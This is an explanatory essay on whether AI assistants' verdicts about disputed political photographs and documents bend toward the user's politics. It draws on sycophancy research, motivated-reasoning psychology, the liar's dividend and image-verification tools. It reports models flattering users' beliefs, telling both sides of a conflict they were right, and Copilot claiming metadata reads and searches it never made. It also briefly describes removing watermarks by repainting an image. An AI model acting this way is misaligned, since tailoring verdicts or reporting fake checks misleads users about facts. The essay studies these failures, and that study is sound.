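# Do AI assistants' verdicts on disputed political images and documents shift toward the user's politics?

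## What it would mean for a verdict to follow the user's politics

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok now answer questions about whether a political photograph, video or document is genuine. An authenticity verdict is an assistant's judgement that the item is what people say it is, or that someone altered it, fabricated it, or gave it the wrong date or place. Researchers have reported since about 2022 that language models, the systems behind these assistants, tend to shift their answers toward what the user believes or wants to hear, which they call sycophancy. If sycophancy affects authenticity verdicts, two people on opposite sides of a dispute could ask about the same evidence and each get the answer that suits their side. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by varying the user's politics while asking about real disputed images. The evidence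 comes from related work in psychology, experiments on sycophancy, tests of chatbots as fact-checkers, and a few public disputes.

In an invented case, a photograph spreads online on the evening after a demonstration. It shows a police officer bringing a baton down on a demonstrator who is kneeling with both hands raised. The caption reads "Police attack peaceful protester, Market Square, Saturday." Ruth, who supports the protest, wants the photograph to be real, and Glenn, who supports the police, wants it to be fake. Each uploads it to the same assistant and asks whether it is real. In fact, a bystander took the picture with a phone, nobody altered it, and the caption gives the correct day and square. The picture cannot show what happened in the minute before the blow.

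The photograph is congenial evidence for Ruth, meaning that it would help her political side if it were authentic, and uncongenial evidence for Glenn. A photograph of a demonstrator striking an officer would reverse these labels.

Glenn's side can gain even if no one shows that the picture is fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this gain the liar's dividend. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on genuine video can call it a fake and hope to escape the consequences. They argued that the dividend grows as the public learns more about fakes. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of real political scandals and then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim raised support for the politician when the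 scandal was presented as text, but largely failed when it was presented as video. People still try the tactic against recordings. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, who dismissed authentic footage as AI-generated in July 2023. Poynter (2026), a journalism nonprofit, reported many "it's AI" comments under genuine video of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents killed in Minneapolis, but we can't tell from comments how many viewers believed them.

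A false claim that an image is fake can help the person making it even if the claim is never accepted. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about war crimes trials, where simply challenging a video can give the defence a procedural advantage. Similarly, an assistant that answers "this may be AI-generated, it is hard to be sure" has already given Glenn most of what he wants, while Ruth needs a positive finding that the picture is genuine. An uncertain answer therefore favours Glenn, though it is sometimes the right one.

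### The questions inside "is this real?"

Ruth and Glenn have each asked at least three questions at once. Did a camera record this scene, or did someone generate or alter it? Are the date and place right? Does the picture prove what the caption says?

Whether a picture is authentic and whether the story told about it is true often have different answers. In January 2026 the White House shared a picture of a protester under arrest in Minneapolis. The arrest was real, but as Poynter recounts, someone had digitally added tears and darkened her skin. Unaltered pictures with false stories are just as familiar. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that supposedly showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers traced it to a US plane in the Philippines in 2013, but forgery-detection software working correctly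 would pass it, because the photograph itself was unaltered.

Journalists deal with this by splitting the question into parts. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a handbook for reporters, lists five checks: provenance (is this the original item, or a copy of something older?), source, date, location and motivation. It puts provenance first because a reporter looking at a copy may get the other four wrong. It also distinguishes the person who posted a picture from the person who took it, and warns that reporters often can't be certain.

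Even a perfect record of provenance doesn't settle whether a picture's caption is true. Some cameras and editing programs can attach a signed history to a file, under a scheme called Content Credentials. Such a history could establish that the bystander's phone took the Market Square picture on Saturday, but not that the demonstrator had been peaceful. The useful question about an altered picture is whether the alteration changes what it shows, since a file's digital fingerprint stops matching even if someone only brightens a face.

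This means an assistant can tilt without saying anything false. Suppose it tells Ruth that the photograph is genuine and dates from Saturday, and tells Glenn that a single frame cannot show what led up to the blow, so he should treat the caption with caution. Both statements are true, but Ruth leaves thinking the assistant confirmed the story, and Glenn leaves thinking it cast doubt on it. A fair comparison therefore has to take each question separately. The same is true of documents, since a leaked police memo may be authentic and correctly dated but not contain the order the leaker says it contains.

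### Why both users should get the same verdict

If Ruth and Glenn had asked whether the police should have wider powers to break up demonstrations, people could reasonably disagree about how an assistant should reply. It might lay out both positions, or answer in terms each of them finds natural. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), who studied political explanations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, concede that the point at which reflecting a user's outlook becomes excessive depends on one's values. But whether a photograph was taken on Saturday is a matter of fact, and Glenn's opinion of the police has no bearing on it.

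Developers accept the principle. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, states that on objective questions the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question (OpenAI, 2025). Elsewhere, it gives an example in which an assistant grades the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem 5 out of 5 for Mike and 4.5 for Maria. The Spec marks this as a violation because only the students' names differed. Applied to the protest photograph, the same rule would mean that Ruth's and Glenn's politics should not change the assistant's verdict.

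Models don't always follow their rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the whole Model Spec and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were text only, so the figures don't directly measure compliance in verdicts on images.

Even-handedness suits a policy question, but it can be a fault when a user asks whether a photograph is real, because that question has an answer. "Supporters of the protest say the photograph is real, while supporters of the police dispute it" sounds balanced but doesn't give that answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies a version of this as sycophancy toward people outside the conversation, in which the model hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of those who reject it.

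An assistant may adapt its tone, detail and vocabulary to the user, but not its verdict or its confidence in that verdict. It can explain reverse image search to Ruth, who has never heard of it, and skip the explanation for Glenn, who uses it at work. It can also tell Glenn that his wariness of viral pictures is sensible. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) holds that politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy are not sycophantic on their own, and become so only when supporting the user replaces independent judgement or due correction. "Almost certainly genuine" and "appears genuine, though fakes are common" both favour authenticity, but they support quite different conclusions. A change in confidence is easy to overlook because assistants mostly express confidence in phrases like these (OpenAI's rules discourage percentages unless the user asks for them).

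A verdict that changes because the user offers evidence is an exception. Suppose Glenn adds that the badge on the officer's shoulder is a design the force dropped two years ago. That claim helps date the image and can be checked, so an assistant that ignored it would be doing its job badly. *BASIL* (2025) raises this as a problem for the whole field, because the prompts researchers write to provoke sycophancy may contain valid evidence, and changing an answer in response can be rational. A rough test is whether the same remark from Ruth would have changed the verdict as much.

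### Sycophancy and its forms

The idea entered AI research as a worry about what training might produce. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to a 2021 essay in which Ajeya Cotra imagined models that would do whatever made people happy in the short term. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that language models tended to repeat back a user's preferred answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later defined this behavior as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, and most papers now use that definition.

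The most studied form is agreement with a stated belief. Glenn writes "this is obviously fake, right?" and the assistant finds reasons to say yes. His remark is an opinion cue, a statement or hint of the user's view on the question at issue. In another form, the assistant answers correctly but backs down when challenged. It tells Glenn that the photograph is genuine, he replies "are you sure?", and it retracts its answer, although he has added no information. Jain and colleagues describe such rebuttals as one of the standard tests.

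Mirroring a worldview is subtler. Here Glenn gives no opinion about the photograph and has only mentioned, some messages earlier, that he volunteers for a police benevolent fund. This is an identity cue, which is information about a user's politics that doesn't include a view on the question. Jain and colleagues use the term "perspective sycophancy" for answers that excessively reflect a user's outlook, and note that a model can adopt an ideological lens without openly endorsing it. Experiments on political cues find the effect in some conditions but not others. This form is the most troubling for disputed images because Glenn has not asked for agreement and would have no reason to suspect that he got it.

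A verdict can follow the user's politics without using the word "fake". *From Preference Data to Personalization* lists forms of sycophancy that include omission, where the model leaves out an awkward consideration, and certainty matching, where it raises or lowers its confidence to match the user's. An assistant could describe every detail of the Market Square picture correctly to Glenn and still do both.

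Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy has to produce an error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reserves the label "sycophantic agreement" for cases where the user's claim is false. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* drops that requirement and looks for cases where the assistant's judgement has been displaced. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a study of mathematical and medical questions that distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, toward a wrong belief, from "progressive" sycophancy, toward a right one. The broader definition seems better for authenticity verdicts. If Ruth is right about the photograph, an assistant that agrees with her only because of who she is will give a correct verdict and score well on a test of accuracy, but it will be wrong when the next picture she likes is a forgery.

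This can happen without anyone intending it. A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly on that prediction. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rewards approval, which tracks truth only as far as the raters can recognise the truth and prefer it. A rater comparing two verdicts on the Market Square photograph often could not check either.

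The ratings used to train assistants favour agreement with the user. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an analysis of roughly 15,000 paired comparisons in which Sharma and colleagues estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of selection by about 6%. The effect is modest, but training applies it repeatedly. Ratings from ordinary users can also encourage agreement. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic after OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

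### Four explanations for a suspicious answer

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth "genuine" and Glenn "probably fake". Sycophancy would explain the difference, but so would chance. If it tells them both "fake", Ruth may accuse it of favouring the police, when it may have just made a mistake. A political tilt that stays the same whoever asks is a fixed lean, which is a different fault from sycophancy and has a different remedy.

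Asking repeatedly and using a second photograph can help distinguish between these. The second photograph is also genuine and shows a demonstrator striking an officer, so this time Glenn wants it to be real and Ruth does not. The invented figures below show how many times out of 100 an assistant would answer "genuine".

| Pattern | Officer strikes demonstrator, Ruth asks | Officer strikes demonstrator, Glenn asks | Demonstrator strikes officer, Ruth asks | Demonstrator strikes officer, Glenn asks |
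|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Fixed lean toward the protesters | 95 | 95 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random variation only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If an assistant is sycophantic, its verdict on a picture changes with the user's politics, and the direction of that change reverses when the picture favors the other side. If it has a fixed political lean, its verdict depends on which side the picture favors, regardless of who asks. Ordinary error depends on neither. For example, both files may have gone through a messaging app, and the assistant may mistake the compression for signs of AI generation. In practice, two photographs are too few to distinguish a lean from ordinary error, because an error specific to one of them would look just like a lean.

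The bottom row is the easiest to forget. Assistants usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. If an assistant has a 70% chance of answering "genuine" to any user, Ruth will hear "genuine" while Glenn hears "fake" in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of single comparisons. About one pair of screenshots in five would then look like political flattery, even though the users' politics had no effect on the answers.

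In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about personal advice, where a single reply rarely shows whether a model is affirming the user too much. They took 1,591 interpersonal conflicts in which online readers had sided with the person telling the story, had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view, and gave both versions to 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. No consistent moral code would produce that result. Photographs allow a cleaner test, because the evidence can stay identical while only the user changes.

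Separating sycophancy from error also requires a baseline. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examines only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors from ignorance are not counted as sycophancy. For the protest photograph, this means asking first with no information about the user. Otherwise, a wrong answer to Glenn might be the same wrong answer that everyone gets. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) adds a complication by measuring how a model's conformity varies with its uncertainty. An assistant that is very unsure whether a picture is genuine may rely on anything else in the conversation, including the user's view.

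The patterns can also occur together. If an assistant's verdicts on the first photograph were 95 for Ruth and 75 for Glenn, and on the second were 30 for Ruth and 50 for Glenn, they would lean strongly toward the protesters and shift 20 points toward the user's politics.

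## How politics shapes what people see in disputed evidence

Since the 1950s, psychologists have shown people on opposite sides of a dispute the same film or document and recorded how differently they interpret it. These experiments show how people's judgements of fact can come to depend on which side they are on, but we can't use them to predict what an AI assistant will do.

This process is usually called motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separated accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Glenn wants the Market Square photograph to be fake, so he has a directional goal. Kunda argued that people with directional goals still can't believe whatever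 they like, because they need a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer. So Glenn might recall the fakes he has seen this year, notice an odd shadow under the officer's arm, and stop looking. Ruth sees the same shadow and has no reason to dwell on it. If Kunda was right, wishes should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with a compressed photograph from an unknown source.

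Experiments on written evidence have shown this uneven scrutiny directly. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 students who supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Both groups thought the study on their own side was better research, although the same design sometimes supported deterrence and sometimes undermined it. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, asked people to put their feelings aside and rate arguments about gun control or affirmative action. Participants still rated their own side's arguments as stronger, and they spent longer on the opposing ones, largely thinking up replies. Carelessness doesn't explain that result, so Glenn may examine the photograph more thoroughly than Ruth does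 and still reach the worse answer.

### The same film, seen from two sides

In November 1951 Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough game of American football. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose, a Dartmouth player broke his leg, and the two campus newspapers printed conflicting accounts of who was to blame. A week after the game, Hastorf and Cantril surveyed students at both colleges for *They Saw a Game* (1954). Among Princeton students, 86% said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Among Dartmouth students, 36% agreed and 53% said both teams had.

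The researchers then showed a film of the game to 48 Dartmouth and 49 Princeton students and asked them to mark every infraction they saw. The students were marking fouls for themselves, although later accounts, including the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, describe them as judging the referee's calls. Both groups counted about four infractions by the Princeton team. The Dartmouth students counted an average of 4.3 by the Dartmouth team, while the Princeton students counted 9.8. Hastorf and Cantril had no neutral viewers, so we can't tell whether Princeton students saw fouls that never happened or Dartmouth students missed about half of the real ones.

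A Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest watched the copy of the film that Princeton had used and couldn't find the infractions he had heard so much about. He wired the college that someone had cut an important part and asked for the missing piece by air mail. He seems to have found it easier to believe that someone had doctored the film than that he had overlooked the fouls.

The study is a weak experiment. The students were not randomly assigned to their colleges, the two groups watched the film weeks apart, and each had been reading its own newspaper since the game. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, objected that psychologists cited the study as proof that people distort what they see without knowing it, which its method could not establish. They then ran a modern version with procedures meant to rule out deliberate favouritism. Participants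 still favoured the teams they preferred, apparently without knowing it, and gave reasons that supported what they had seen.

*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) used material much closer to the Market Square photograph. About 200 American adults acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police, who had broken up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building. Every juror watched the same video, but the researchers told half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the other half that the protesters opposed the ban on openly gay people in the US military and were outside a recruitment centre.

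*I see "They Saw a Protest"*, a blog post from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, explains that no stock footage could pass for both kinds of protest. So the team filmed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the winter of 2009, when a visit by the Westboro church, known for preaching against gay people, drew a large counter-demonstration. In a trial run, judges and lawyers who watched the edited video believed whichever story the researchers told them.

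A questionnaire sorted the jurors by whether they leaned toward hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. The table gives the percentage of each group who said the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

| Juror's outlook | "Abortion clinic" | "Recruitment centre" |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39 | 74 |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76 | 45 |
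| Hierarchical and individualist | 62 | 83 |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56 | 35 |

Every group's answers shifted by at least 21 percentage points when the cause changed, but the shifts nearly cancelled out. With the four groups weighted equally, 58% saw blocking at the clinic and 59% at the recruitment centre, so anyone who looked only at the overall figures would conclude that the description made no difference. An assistant's verdicts could also look steady on average if they moved one way for Ruth and the other way for Glenn. The percentages for individual groups are rough, since each is based on about 25 people on average.

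Kahan's jurors had no reason to doubt that the video was genuine, but they disagreed about what it showed. For Ruth and Glenn, the equivalent question is whether the picture proves the caption. Clearer footage seems to narrow such disagreements without ending them. The US Supreme Court once put a police video of a car chase on its website, confident that any reasonable viewer would see what the majority of justices saw. In an earlier experiment, members of Kahan's research group showed that video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but opinion still divided sharply along cultural and ideological lines.

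### Wishes or prior beliefs?

It is tempting to conclude that people saw what they wanted to see. There is another explanation, which requires no wanting at all.

Suppose Ruth and Glenn both care only about the truth. Ruth has read for years that this police force beats peaceful demonstrators, so before looking closely she thinks there is an 80% chance that the photograph is genuine. Glenn has read different things and puts the chance at 30%. Both then notice that the buildings match Market Square, which they agree is three times as likely if the picture is genuine as if it is fake. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, Ruth ends at 92% and Glenn at 56%. They still disagree, even though they gave the evidence the same weight. People can also scrutinize a report more harshly without being biased, because a report that contradicts much other evidence is more likely than most to contain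 a mistake.

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argued that people who want the truth about climate change may still reject evidence because they trust different sources. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argued that the usual experimental design doesn't isolate political motives. Researchers randomly decide whether people see information that suits their politics, but people's prior beliefs also go along with their politics. The same objection applies to *They Saw a Protest*, because changing the protesters' cause changed both whom the jurors wanted to win and how they expected the protesters to behave.

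*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. People rated otherwise identical information more favourably when it suited their side, with an average correlation of .245, equivalent to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. Liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255) hardly differed. This is good evidence that the pattern exists on both sides, but much weaker evidence about its cause, because pooling experiments can't remove a flaw they share.

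Later research has also failed to support some of the more dramatic claims. Lord and colleagues reported that mixed evidence drove their two groups further apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for this backlash in three large survey experiments and did not find it. People may judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still shift their views slightly toward it.

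A biased answer does not always reflect a biased perception. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed Americans two unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which contained more people. One crowd was clearly larger, but 15% of Trump voters picked the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Schaffner and Luks concluded that some of these Trump voters knew the correct answer and were using the question to show support for Trump.

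Randomising the motive itself gives a cleaner test, and DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) came close to doing so in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had GPT-4.1 argue with them for three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the group with the strongest warning, compared with 1.20 points without a warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Because the warnings were randomly assigned, prior beliefs about economics can't account for the gap. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they weren't merely discounting a biased source, as a sensible person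 might, because that would presumably have taken less effort.

Differences in prior beliefs are a much weaker excuse for an assistant than for people. Ruth and Glenn have had different experiences, but they ask the same model the same question about the same photograph. If it gives them different verdicts, its background beliefs about the police can't explain the difference, unless it treats the identity of the person asking as evidence about the picture.

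### Experts and the side that hires them

An AI assistant serves a user but doesn't support a football team or have a stake in the protest, so a hired expert is a closer human comparison than a partisan. Records from real cases had long suggested that experts retained by opposing sides give the same offender different scores. But lawyers could have produced that pattern by choosing experts whose opinions already suited them.

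In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same four case files, and falsely led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on a psychopathy checklist and on the Static-99R, a test that predicts whether a sex offender will commit another sexual offence. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was stronger on the psychopathy checklist, which leaves more to the examiner's judgement.

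Since the experts had not chosen their side, prior beliefs about crime can't easily explain the gap. Loyalty, the hope of more work and how the lawyer presented the case might each have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The experts also did not recognise the problem in themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard (*Bias in the Court*) that after the team sent participants their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and older experts blamed younger ones.

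Irrelevant information can sway experts even when they have no client. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) secretly retested five experienced fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints that each had declared a match some years earlier. This time the researchers described the prints as the ones the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their answer. The sample was tiny, but the prints were the same and the story had no bearing on whether they matched. Some forensic laboratories use blinding to keep such stories from examiners. Glenn's earlier remark that he volunteers for a police benevolent fund is also irrelevant information, and the assistant receives it in the same conversation as the photograph.

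Professional training can limit the influence of politics on judgement. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public two legal interpretation problems written to provoke a political split. The public divided along cultural lines, and the law students slightly less so, but the judges and lawyers did not. The same judges were as polarised as everyone else about climate change and marijuana, so their resistance extended only to the work they had trained for.

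These results don't contradict Murrie's, because judges have no client and lawyers share a method for reading statutes, whereas scoring a stranger for psychopathy depends heavily on impression. This suggests, though none of these studies tested it, that an assistant's verdict should be harder to shift when it is based on specific checks of source, date and place than when it is based on an overall sense that a picture looks wrong.

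### When a politician calls a real scandal fake

In most of these experiments, people accepted the evidence as genuine but disagreed about what it meant. Experiments on the liar's dividend address authenticity more directly. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how people respond when a politician calls a real scandal misinformation. They used scandals involving two Democrats and two Republicans who were no longer in office. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

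When the scandal appeared as text, appealing to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Partisan motives don't fully explain these effects. Blaming opponents raised support most within the politician's own party, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also raised support by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

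In February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor appealing to uncertainty helped a politician whom people had seen on video. When the researchers repeated the study in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while appealing to uncertainty again had no effect. They couldn't say why the result had changed. Between the two studies, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, but the second study also came just after an election.

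Across the studies, the politicians' claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some respondents may have accepted that the event happened and rallied behind the politician anyway, so the higher support known as a liar's dividend does not by itself show that people judged the evidence fake.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, asked directly about authenticity. Early in 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of an American state politician slurring through a speech. Each person saw a clip of one of two politicians, then read either a claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), the average ratings for the two clips were 5.2 and 4.1 among those who read the deepfake claim, and 4.1 and 3.3 among those who read the apology. Those who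 read the false claim also saw the politicians as more capable leaders.

The comparison may exaggerate the claim's effect. An apology concedes that the clip is real, so some of the gap could come from the apology lowering suspicion, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group that read neither statement. Still, few of these viewers can have felt loyal to a Texas or Connecticut state legislator, so a flat assertion from an interested party seems to have been enough to influence their view of a real video. An assistant may encounter such assertions in the user's message and in the news coverage it finds when it searches.

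### Giving the model a side

Researchers have also looked for motivated reasoning in language models. One approach is to give the model a persona by instructing it to answer as a particular kind of person. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) showed that a persona can worsen a model's reasoning on unrelated questions. Models playing a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than models playing an able-bodied person, and biased assumptions appeared in 96% of the test sets. In other experiments, researchers gave models a political affiliation, or an occupation and a goal, and reported effects resembling human motivated reasoning.

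In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the material from four political experiments on people, mostly without assigning the models a persona. In one of the original experiments, people who were told they would have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position on a 2007 energy law. The researchers compared how support rose and fell across conditions in people and in models, using a measure on which 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

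No model's responses closely matched people's. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 on the energy experiment and −0.26 on one about oil drilling and immigration. Many models declined to answer so often that only three of the ten gave enough responses in all four experiments. Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic descriptions in one of the experiments but still found no human-like pattern.

This result offers only limited reassurance. The questions were about policy opinions, which have no correct answer for a model to move away from, and most of the models were small. Asking a model to justify its party affiliation would also probably have little effect if nobody has assigned it a party. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that models distort evidence as people do whenever a prompt contains the right political triggers.

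Neither approach tests what happens to Ruth and Glenn, because a role given to the model differs from a cue about the user. A model told "You are a retired police officer who distrusts protesters. Is this photograph real?" may be following instructions when it answers "probably fake", because it was asked to imitate someone who would say that. If Glenn writes "I'm a retired police officer. Is this photograph real?", he is asking for the assistant's own judgement, and "probably fake" is a wrong answer.

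A model that succeeds at the first task can produce the partisan reading of a picture. Whether it offers that reading to a partisan depends on what it infers about the user's hopes and on whether its training rewarded satisfying them. A model might imitate police supporters badly but still have learned that agreeable answers earn good ratings, or it might imitate them perfectly and give every user the same verdict.

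## How an assistant decides whether an image or document is genuine, and how often it is wrong

When Ruth uploads the Market Square photograph and asks whether it is real, the assistant may examine the picture, draw on what it learned in training, search the web, look for earlier copies, and check the file for a watermark or provenance record before it gives a verdict. Few assistants do all of this every time, and the user often can't tell which checks the assistant ran. Every check has weaknesses, and most of them apply to a photograph that a bystander took a few hours ago.

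### Looking, remembering and searching

Assistants that accept pictures run on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. The model divides the picture into patches, converts each patch into numbers and processes them along with the words of the question. It can then describe the baton and the raised hands, read a shop sign in the background, and notice crude signs of fabrication such as an extra finger. Sometimes these details are enough to work out where a picture was taken. In 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots, and most of them used out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest to find the exact spot, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). But inspecting a picture can't establish that it is genuine, because a good fake has no visible flaws.

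A model's training data helps it assess famous pictures and old hoaxes, but not an event that took place after the data ended, such as a protest last Saturday. The model has learned only what such protests usually look like, and it may answer from that. Most of the chatbots the Tow Center tested recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, usually Pope Francis, and so also got the date wrong. CJR suggests that the training data contained far more pictures of Francis.

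Searching the web can fill the gap, but most of these chatbots searched for their own written description of the picture rather than the picture itself. A description can match photographs of many different events. One version of ChatGPT mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Ukraine, because "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. Early mistakes also led to later ones. Grok saw "Venice Beach" on a shirt in a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia and concluded that the flood was in Venice.

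Reverse image search tools such as TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a fingerprint and look for files that match. If a copy from 2019 turns up, the caption dating the picture to Saturday is false. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence either way, because neither the bystander's photograph nor a fake made this afternoon would have earlier copies. In the Tow Center test, GPT-5 wrongly labelled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press if it were real. The press had published the photograph, but the search missed it.

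Assistants can also report checks they never made. When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot claimed to have read the metadata of a screenshot that had none, run three reverse image searches and consulted US copyright records. It then attributed the picture to "John Smith" in Moscow. Invented checks like these can make a verdict look better supported to users than it is.

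### Watermarks and signed records

An image carries a watermark only if the company whose software made it has chosen to add one. The software alters the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, in a pattern that matching software can detect. The best-known watermark is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, describes it as a signal inside the content itself, which should survive cropping, compression and screenshots.

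Content Credentials are signed records of a file's history that some cameras and programs, including image generators, can attach to it. They follow a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Unlike a watermark detector, such a record can give Ruth positive evidence that a camera took the picture. But taking a screenshot or re-saving the file can remove the record. If the photograph reached Ruth through a messaging app, the record has probably been lost, so she can't conclude anything from its absence.

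Detecting a watermark is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, because images from other sources almost never contain one. DeepMind researchers reported in October 2025 that a version of SynthID for partner companies caught 99.72% of marked images under the worst distortions they tried, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. These are Google's own figures, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Failing to find a watermark is weak evidence that an image is genuine, because many generators never add one.

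Suppose, for illustration, that half the suspicious pictures people upload are AI fakes, and that generators using SynthID made 30% of those fakes. At DeepMind's rates, detecting a watermark raises the chance that a picture is an AI fake from 50% to 99.7%, while finding no watermark lowers it only to 41%.

An image with a SynthID watermark may still show a real scene, because SynthID marks images that were edited with AI as well as ones that were generated by it. Someone who brightened the bystander's photograph with Google's tools could add a watermark to it, and a supporter of the police could do this deliberately to discredit the photograph. People can also remove watermarks. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes using a home computer to pass a generated image through a second model that repaints it slightly and destroys the watermark.

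Results also depend on which tool the user picks. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) compares it with the older options. OpenAI describes its checker on its website, and a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) describes Meta's. The table shows what each tool covered in late 2026.

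| Tool | What it can recognise |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | SynthID in media from Google's AI tools |
| OpenAI's verification site | SynthID and C2PA records in images and audio from OpenAI's tools |
| SynthID Detector site | SynthID in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow |
| Meta's public scanner | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal |

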